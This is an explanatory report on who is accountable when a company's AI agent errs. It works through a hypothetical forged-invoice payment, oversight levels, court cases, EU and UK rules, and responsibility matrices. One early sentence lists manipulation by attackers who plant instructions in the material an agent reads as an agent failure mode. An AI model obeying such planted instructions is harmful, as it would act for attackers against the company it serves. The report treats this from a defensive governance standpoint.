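# Accountability and human oversight for AI agents in company workflows

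## AI agents in company work and the terms used to govern them

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Companies use agents to pay invoices, screen job applicants, answer customers and change program code. There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. The term "agentic AI" is even less precise. IMDA uses it for systems of one or more agents. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says it generally means several coordinated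 agents that divide up a task and work for long periods with little supervision.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only produces text, and any further action is up to the person reading it. Given a supplier's invoice, a chatbot can pull out the amount and draft a reply. An agent with the right tools can open the mailbox, read the invoice, look up the purchase order, compare the two, start the bank transfer and record it in the accounts.

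Companies automated invoice payment long before language models, using prewritten rules such as paying a listed supplier if the total equals the order. Such a program does the same thing every time and stops when it meets a case its rules do not cover, for example when a supplier spreads one order over two invoices. An agent can often work out what the two invoices are and carry on. This flexibility also introduces new errors. IMDA's list includes calls to nonexistent tools, calls to the right tool with the wrong input, and manipulation by attackers who plant instructions in the material the agent reads. According to IMDA, most company deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

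Estimates of how common AI agents are vary widely with who is surveyed and what is counted. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual global survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion report scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) gives a higher figure, 62%, because it counted organisations that are building or testing agents as well as those deploying them. ONS, the British statistics office, found that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology in June 2026, but it gives no separate figure for agents.

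Estimates of how many companies use AI agents differ widely, and much of the gap comes from the choice of respondents. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a global survey of executives from spring 2025, put adoption of agentic AI at 35% of organisations. In the same months, for *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology telephoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees and weighted the answers to match the real mix of company sizes. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about one business in a hundred. Agents are therefore fairly common in very large companies, but in the typical small firm they were still rare, at least in 2025.

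### The forged invoice

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day. The company bought the agent platform from a software firm, which uses a language model from a separate developer. The company's finance director decided to use the agent and set its limits. The agent makes payments of up to £10,000 without anyone checking them first. Larger payments wait until a clerk approves or rejects them on a screen.

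An invoice for £14,000 arrives in the name of a real supplier. The layout, order number and amount are correct, but the bank account belongs to a fraudster. The agent matches the invoice to the order and proposes the payment, the clerk approves it, and the company pays the fraudster. Two weeks later, the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

In AI governance, "deployer" means the company that uses an AI system in its own work, as opposed to the firm that built it. The platform firm and the model developer are further up what IMDA calls the value chain. The supplier is outside that chain and may not know that an agent handles its invoices.

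### What the agent may touch and how much it decides

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

An agent's action-space and its autonomy can vary independently. An agent that may read every invoice and order and investigate discrepancies as it judges best, but cannot move money, has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. An agent that can make transfers of any size, but must follow a written procedure and get a clerk's consent before each one, has a large action-space and little autonomy. In IMDA's scheme, the scope of an agent's actions affects how severe a mistake can be, and autonomy affects how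 likely a mistake is. The first agent could misread invoices every day, but it could not send money to a fraudster.

Autonomy is also something that people choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define it as how far an agent's design lets it act without the user's involvement. They argue that developers can set this level separately from the agent's capability, so a highly capable agent may still have to ask permission at every turn. Feng and colleagues describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA draws on their essay for its own scale, which has four levels and no equivalent of the consultant:

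1. "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action. The clerk would confirm each step in the handling of each invoice.
2. "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause the agent or take over its work at any time. The clerk would approve all 1,000 payments, but not the database searches behind them.
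3. "Agent operates, human approves": the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. This is the company's arrangement, with its £10,000 limit.
4. "Agent operates, human observes": the agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. All 1,000 payments would go out, the forged one included.

The first three levels put a human in the loop, meaning the agent cannot take certain steps until a person approves them. A checkpoint is the point in the workflow where the agent must stop and wait for approval. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. IMDA's fourth level could mean this, but its wording also fits a company that only reads the records a week later. The difference is important for payments because an auditor who finds the forged invoice after a week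 cannot stop the transfer.

Staff time is a strong reason to move down the list. At one minute per payment, 1,000 approvals take nearly 17 hours, more than two clerks can work in an ordinary day. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability have different meanings, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, and several people can share it. For example, the clerk is responsible for reviewing large payments, and an engineer may be responsible for testing the agent. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear the consequences. The finance director is accountable to the board for the lost £14,000, even without having seen the invoice. Liability is accountability that a court or regulator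 can enforce, as when a court orders the company to pay the real supplier.

Ransbotham and colleagues found that 76% of their respondents view agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. The comparison has some merit for tasks, because a company can give an agent work that a clerk used to do, but it fails for accountability. An agent has no job to lose and no money to pay damages, and a board that questions it about a forged invoice gets more text from the same model, so a person or a company has to bear the consequences.

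### Oversight and explanation

Human oversight covers the ways people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, such as the clerk's approval screen or a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the bank. Oversight can be formally in place but achieve little, for example because of automation bias or rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, and a clerk who has approved hundreds of correct payments in a row may be prone to it. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without examining it.

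A reviewer's catch rate is easy to confuse with their override rate. The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer detects, and the override rate is the share of all the agent's proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose the agent sends the reviewer 50 proposals in a day, of which 4 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 5, including only 1 of the wrong ones. The override rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%, which could make the reviewer seem diligent, but the catch rate is 1 out of 4, or 25%. The company can calculate the override rate from its records. To calculate the catch rate, it must also find the errors that nobody noticed.

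Explainability is the ability to explain, in terms people can understand, why a system made a particular decision. For the forged invoice, the explanation might be that the order number and amount matched, but the agent never compared the bank account with the one on file. The working definition in MIT Sloan's *What is artificial intelligence explainability?* also includes trust, describing a quality that lets users "understand and trust" how models work. It seems better to leave trust out of the definition, because a fluent but false explanation can increase the clerk's trust in a payment while worsening their understanding of it.

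A rationale is a reason for a decision that the AI model itself writes out. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision. A rationale can sound plausible without being faithful. A company can check it against the audit trail, which is the stored record of what the agent read, decided and did, when, and under whose authority.

Interpretability is a narrower, more technical field in which researchers examine the numerical activity inside a model to find out how it turns an input into an output. An interpretability researcher might ask which internal signals responded to the changed bank account. The clerk wants to know whether anyone checked the account, and the audit trail can often show that without any examination of the model's internals. A deployer that uses someone else's model through a platform usually has no access to those internals.

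### Who is accountable for the forged invoice?

The question has no single answer, because people who ask it may want to know different things. The supplier wants to know who legally owes it the money. Its contract is with the company, so its claim is against the company, whatever software the company used. The company may then try to recover the loss from the platform firm, and its chances depend largely on the contract between them. The model developer may have no contract with either the supplier or the company.

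As a managerial matter, the board wants to know who inside the company must explain the loss and put things right. The finance director chose the agent, set the £10,000 limit and assigned the clerk to review payments above it. The clerk approved this payment. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them both "remain accountable", but this does not settle how to divide accountability between a director and a clerk. That depends largely on what the clerk could see. If the screen showed the order number and the amount, but no sign that the bank account had changed, a careful clerk would probably have approved the payment too.

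The engineers will ask what made the agent propose the payment. The first cause they find will be that nothing in the process compared the account on the invoice with the account on file. The company's instructions to the agent may have left out that check, which would be the company's fault. The platform may have had no tool for looking up supplier accounts, which would be the fault of the platform firm, or of the company for buying a platform that lacked the tool. Or the model may have retrieved the correct account and overlooked the mismatch, which would be at least partly the model developer's fault. Without an audit trail that records which documents the agent opened and which tools it called, the engineers may be unable to tell these faults apart.

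## Who answers to outsiders when a company's agent does harm

The law treats a company as a person that can own money, sign contracts and be sued for damages. Software has no such status, so an outsider who loses money through an AI agent has to claim against the company that deployed it or a firm that built or supplied it. Long-standing law on contract, negligence and discrimination governs most of these claims, and newer European rules on AI and automated decisions add further duties.

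### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket, applied six days later, and got no refund.

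In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, the airline argued without explanation that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Likening the chatbot to an employee would not have helped the airline either, because a business generally answers for what its human representatives tell customers in the course of their work.

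The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which occurs when a business doesn't take reasonable care to give a customer accurate information, and the customer reasonably relies on that information and loses money. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another, or check one against the other. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that should have cost 979.48, so the damages were $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

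Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, and this one left two defences open. The standard was reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a stronger defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied the relevant part, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those terms could have protected it.

California has since barred the airline's main argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took proper care, or that something else caused the loss.

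### When an outsider can sue the vendor

Moffatt had bought tickets from the airline and did not need to find out who built the chatbot. Job applicants are in a different position, because many employers may use the same screening software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for recommending applicants disadvantages people by race, age and disability. The claims rest mainly on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a protected group.

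Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer, and the discrimination statutes mainly target employers. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an "agent" of the employers. "Agent" has its legal meaning here, someone who acts on another's behalf, and refers to Workday the company, not its software. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but that its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The court also wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), and the EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported the agency theory.

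The July 2024 opinion also distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. If other courts adopt that distinction, vendors of AI agents will face more legal risk than vendors of fixed-rule programs, because customers buy agents largely to make judgements for them. The employer can still be sued in either case.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which lets Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join. Workday speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that Workday can still argue, once both sides have exchanged evidence, that the applicants' situations are too different for one case. In January 2026 Workday argued that the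 federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position that HR Dive notes two federal appeals courts have taken. The age claim continued, and Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order of 6 March 2026 changed little.

On 22 June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed part of the latest complaint but kept the claims under California employment law. She kept them because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. If that reasoning holds, applicants elsewhere may be able to use the law of a vendor's home state. By August the dispute had moved on to who must hand over the applicant data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The rulings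 establish that applicants may sue a vendor like Workday, but at that point no court had decided whether its software discriminated.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies before anyone has suffered harm. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this category because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and scoring individuals' creditworthiness but not paying invoices. An agent's legal treatment therefore depends mainly on the work a company gives it, so two companies using the same platform can have very different obligations.

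The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer. Article 14 is about design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges the provider to supply a system whose overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
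- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell job applicants and others when a system helps make decisions about them.

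The two articles fit together imperfectly. In their study of how the Act treats automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe an uneven split of responsibility between providers and deployers, and an awareness requirement that authorities will find hard to enforce. A provider can warn of automation bias in its manual and still sell an interface that makes approving easier than checking. The deployer may then give its reviewer 200 cases an hour. Whether reviewers can in practice do what Article 14 describes is a separate question for experiments to answer.

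Under Article 25, a deployer can also take on a provider's duties without writing any code, by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A company that used its invoice agent to rank job applications could fall under this rule. The original supplier then stops being the provider but must cooperate. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists what the supplier must provide: documentation, known limitations, and technical access for testing. The 2026 amendment to the Act allows fines for breaches of this duty.

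That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections contain Articles 14, 25 and 26.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Date for Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Support staff in understanding AI | 2 February 2025 |
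| 14 | Provider | Build a system that people can oversee and stop | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor, keep logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, with doubts |

Of the four articles, only Article 4 applies to the invoice agent, because it covers all AI systems. The amendment softened it, so companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

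Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that made a decision about them based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The amendment to the EU AI Act did not change the article's application date, because the article is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates.

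A rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 today would still face two objections. First, the article covers "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Second, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed it in the same amendment if they had meant to. The wording seems to support the objections somewhat more than the reply, but only a court can settle the matter.

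### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Applicants and borrowers in the EU can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out the exceptions: the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or a law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Britain relaxed its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most fully automated decisions if the company offers similar safeguards.

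The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Data protection authorities have long held that a token reviewer does not count, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule even harder to avoid in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected this, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

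SCHUFA and Mobley reach suppliers by different legal routes, but in both cases the supplier argued that its customer made the decision, and the court looked at how much of that decision the customer had handed over. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Boardman concludes from SCHUFA that Article 22 duties fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. A firm that sells scores or rankings from an AI agent could be in the same position.

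The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in its preamble. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the CJEU largely settled the question in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing too low. The court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

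datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, under which the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula does not meet that standard, because few people could follow it. The court suggested that it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company pleads trade secrecy, it must hand the contested information to the authority or court, which weighs the two interests. For AI agents, the words "actually applied" seem to call for a faithful explanation, so a merely plausible rationale would not be enough.

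Article 86 of the AI Act will reach further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output. A company that keeps a real human decision-maker would therefore still owe the explanation. Under Article 22, genuine human review takes the decision outside the rule unless, as in SCHUFA, the score already counts as the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86, like those in Dun & Bradstreet, must enable consumers to challenge a decision.

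### Named managers in Britain, state rules in America

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and other financial firms must set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a regulatory rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, provided it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regime has no separate rule for AI, so the manager who runs an activity is also responsible for any agent used in it.

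Senior managers keep this duty when they outsource the work. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly before a botched computer migration in 2018. A senior manager whose bank buys an AI agent from a supplier could be penalised in the same way. Article 26 of the AI Act concerns the person who approves the agent's actions, while the British rule applies to the executive who decided how many approvals that person must handle. However, the executive answers to the regulator, and an injured customer's claim is still against the firm.

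The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, and state laws differ. In California, companies must comply with privacy regulations on automated decision-making from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People get notice, access to information about the logic and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. To stay outside the rules, a company needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so an employee who automatically approves everything would not qualify.

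Colorado went further in 2024, with a law that put a duty of care on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 and worked on a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text may not reflect what companies there must now do.

### What a contract with the vendor can shift

A deployer can pass part of the cost of a failure back to its vendor by contract. A warranty is the vendor's promise that something is true of the product, such as that the agent checks every payee's bank account against the deployer's records. If the promise proves false, the deployer can claim its loss. An indemnity is the vendor's promise to cover specified losses or claims. Large AI vendors have advertised indemnities against copyright claims, but a deployer will probably have to negotiate cover for an agent's mistaken payments.

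Vendors limit these promises. A common term caps the vendor's total liability at one year's fees, and other terms exclude indirect losses or losses caused by the customer's own settings. Even when an indemnity applies, the customer can recover only what the vendor is able to pay.

The contract between the vendor and the deployer binds only those two firms. A customer with a claim against the deployer can ignore it, and the deployer must pay first and recover the money from the vendor afterwards. Regulatory duties also stay with the deployer, which can hire a contractor to monitor a high-risk system but is still bound by Article 26. A company has more scope to limit its liability through its own terms with customers, though consumer law restricts those terms. Air Canada raised this defence but failed to document it.

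People harmed by an agent can sometimes sue its vendor directly, as Mobley did. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, gives them another way to claim by treating software as a product. It covers individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a company's mistaken payment.

### Who bears the £14,000

The supplier's claim is against the company. Paying the fraudster normally does not settle the debt, so the company still owes £14,000.

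The company has a better argument if the fraud began on the supplier's side. In a 2018 American case, *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford*, a hacker got into a car dealer's email account and sent false payment instructions to the buyer of 20 vehicles, who wired about $736,000 to the wrong account. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again. An appeals court sent the case back because the side better placed to prevent the loss might have to bear some or all of it. In such a dispute, the company's own checks would be evidence, and its case would be weaker if its agent had never compared the bank account with the one on file.

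The bank is unlikely to help, because Britain's mandatory reimbursement scheme for people tricked into sending money covers only consumers, very small businesses and charities, not a company that pays 1,000 invoices a day. The fraudster is liable, but the money is probably gone.

The company's remaining possible claim is against the platform firm. The claim is good if the firm warranted that the agent would check bank accounts and the audit trail shows that the agent did not, but weak if the company's staff switched the check off or never gave the agent access to supplier records.

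A liability cap high enough to cover one forged invoice might be too low to cover several. Suppose the cap is £60,000, and a fraudster who knows the approval limit is £10,000 sends twenty forged invoices for £9,500 each. The agent pays them all without a human check. The loss is £190,000, and even a successful claim leaves the company £130,000 short. The approval limit and the liability cap come from different documents, and probably different departments, but together they determine how much the company can lose.

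## How companies divide responsibility among their own people and suppliers

At the invoice company, the finance director who set the approval limit and the lawyer who agreed to the liability cap could each do their job properly without knowing the other's figure. The company is legally accountable for the result, but it can mostly decide for itself who should compare the two figures. If it hasn't assigned that task before money goes missing, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

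### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has published advice on how to make these decisions, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May and incorporated comments from more than 60 companies. Mondaq's *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework* notes that the framework is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

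The framework advises companies to assess and limit an agent's risks before launch, make people accountable for it, add technical controls, and prepare users to work with it responsibly. Under accountability, IMDA gives an example of how a deployer might divide the duties among its own staff:

- Decision makers, such as board members, executives and department heads, set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems.
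- Product teams design the agent, test it, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and regularly attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses.
- Users attend training, follow the usage rules and report faults promptly.

In the invoice company, the finance director is a decision maker and the clerk is a user. The list contains only tasks, so it divides responsibility without assigning accountability. Every group could do its work and the company could still pay the fraudster. The list also omits lawyers and risk officers, the people most likely to know about the liability cap.

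IMDA advises giving each agent its own verifiable identity in a central register, so that the company knows which agents it has and can remove those it no longer needs. It says the company should tie this identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Only a link to a human user makes clear who is responsible, because someone must still answer for a supervising agent, and people in a department may each assume that a colleague is in charge.

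### Duties along the supply chain

Besides the deployer, IMDA identifies model developers, platform providers, system providers who build the application, and firms that supply the agent's tools. One company can have several roles. If the invoice company had built its own agent on a rented platform, it would be both system provider and deployer.

A sensible division makes each firm responsible for what it can see and change. The model developer can replace the model. The platform firm controls the connection to the bank and the format of the logs. The invoice company controls the agent's instructions, its payment limit and the list of supplier accounts. None of them can do the others' checks, so the invoice company needs to know in advance which checks the other two perform.

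IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts and to ask vendors to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data. Deployers should also look for features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it calls. If a vendor cannot supply them, the deployer should consider another product, build its own, or give the agent less to do. For example, if the platform does not record which supplier files the agent opened, the company might reduce the £10,000 limit until the platform does.

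Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), sets firmer expectations for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 hold them accountable for AI in their services even when another firm built or runs it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Before adopting a vendor's tool, an institution should assess how transparent and explainable the model is and plan for unexpected behaviour. If it cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the tool, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). A deployer can therefore hand much of the work to a supplier, but it needs someone on its own staff with enough knowledge and authority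 to stop using that supplier.

### How PwC Singapore divides the work

The professional services firm PwC contributed a case from its Singapore office to the framework. Its in-house development team, the AI Factory, built an application that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. A user specifies the sections. Three agents, working mostly one after another, then retrieve source material and write a draft in seconds, using templates that PwC maintains.

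According to IMDA, PwC Singapore divides accountability for the application among four parties. A use case owner confirms that the application serves a real business need, remains accountable for its responsible use, and ensures that people oversee it. The Technology Risk Management team advises on controls, access rights and data sources. The AI Factory writes the prompts, chooses the model, builds the guardrails and monitors the application. Users or subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness, and approve it before anyone relies on it.

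PwC Singapore has a use case owner, a role missing from IMDA's general list. The risk team advises the owner, who still makes the decision and remains accountable for it. The AI Factory also handles changes to the underlying model through a formal process. Without such a process, a clerk might notice that an agent has become less reliable but have no way of knowing that the vendor had replaced its model.

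PwC described its own arrangement and gave no error figures, so the case shows how a careful division of responsibility was designed but not how well it works. The task is also easier to govern than paying invoices, because a specialist can correct a bad draft before anyone uses it. The invoice company sends most of its payments without review and may never recover one that goes to a fraudster.

### A responsibility matrix for the invoice agent

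Project managers have long divided work with a table called a responsibility matrix, or RACI chart. The initials stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person has the final say. Those consulted give advice before the decision, and those informed hear about it afterwards.

Several people can do the work, but exactly one person is accountable for each decision. If two people are accountable, each may assume that the other has checked, and nobody can settle a disagreement between them.

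The matrix below is one way to fill in the roles for the invoice agent. It adds a payments manager, who supervises the clerks and reports to the finance director.

| Decision | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent's scope, including the £10,000 limit | Payments manager drafts the proposal | Finance director | Security team, lawyer, engineer | Board, clerks |
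| Change the agent's instructions | Engineer writes and tests the change | Payments manager | Security team, a clerk | Finance director |
| Pay an invoice above £10,000 | Clerk checks and approves it | Payments manager | Buyer who placed the order | Supplier |
| Pay an invoice of £10,000 or less | Agent pays; a clerk later checks a sample | Payments manager | Nobody | Supplier |
| Respond to an incident | Engineer suspends the agent; clerk calls the bank | Finance director | Security team, lawyer, platform firm | Board, affected supplier |

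The payments manager is a better choice than the clerk to be accountable for every payment the clerk approves, because the manager decides how many payments each clerk must review and can ask the engineer to change what the screen shows. The clerk must still check payments properly and can face consequences for skipping the check. The agent appears only in the column for work.

After the forged invoice, the board can use the matrix to see whom to question. The payments manager must explain why the payment went out, and the finance director must explain why the company approved an agent that never compared bank accounts. Questioning both does not break the rule, because they answer for different decisions.

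Consulting the lawyer about the agent's scope could have prevented the larger loss, in which a fraudster sends twenty invoices for £9,500 each. A lawyer who knew about the £60,000 liability cap might have asked how much the agent could pay out in a day without review. The finance director could then have limited unreviewed payments to new bank accounts to £60,000 a day, to keep each day's loss within the cap.

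A matrix covers only the decisions that someone thought to list. This one does not assign the decision to change a supplier's bank details, which the fraudster exploited. It also has no row for model updates, which the developer can make without asking the company. Agents make such omissions more likely because they choose many of their own steps. IMDA observes that their autonomy complicates the traditional way of assigning responsibility, which relies on fixed workflows. The company cannot list every step an agent might take, but it can assign the decisions that set the agent's limits and add a row whenever an incident reveals a gap.

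### Agent managers

Some management writers propose a dedicated job, the agent manager, for the person who directs one or more agents day to day. This person would set an agent's goals, read its records, correct its instructions and decide when it can safely do more without approval. In the invoice company, the payments manager already has most of these duties. The argument for a separate job is that few people know both what a correct payment looks like and how to test a change to an agent's instructions. But a specialist from outside the finance department might know too little about payments to notice problems, and the company would have to add another contributor to the matrix.

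Managing an agent is only partly like managing a person. An employee can learn from a conversation with their manager about a mistake, and may object to a bad instruction to protect their own reputation. An agent's behaviour usually changes only when someone alters its instructions, tools, stored information or model, so an agent manager who cannot get those things changed has little ability to correct it.

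The number of agents per manager also limits oversight. Suppose one person manages 40 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day. Checking 1% of those actions, at a minute each, would take nearly seven hours a day. With many more agents, the manager's responsibility would be mostly nominal.

Even so, a register of names is a useful start, because to compile it the company has to find out which agents have no owner. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is developing a register of the agents public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November 2026: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Under the MAS guidelines, financial institutions will have to keep an inventory of their AI that includes the people accountable for it. The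 Straits Times reports that the inventory must be ready by October 2027.

### Owners without control

Many people can contribute to an agent without anyone being responsible for the whole. For a payments agent, a manager may write the requirements, an engineer the instructions, and a platform firm the connection to the bank, while a security team looks for ways to attack the system. They could all do good work without anyone asking whether the agent compares bank accounts. Companies that sell agents have not solved this problem either. In July 2026, Hans Dekkers, who runs IBM's Asia-Pacific business, acknowledged that there was no straight answer on who owns an agent's mistakes, according to The Business Times' *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*.

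Naming an owner can make matters worse if the company picks someone with little control over the automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Elish argues that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

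Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the faulty filter that set off the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

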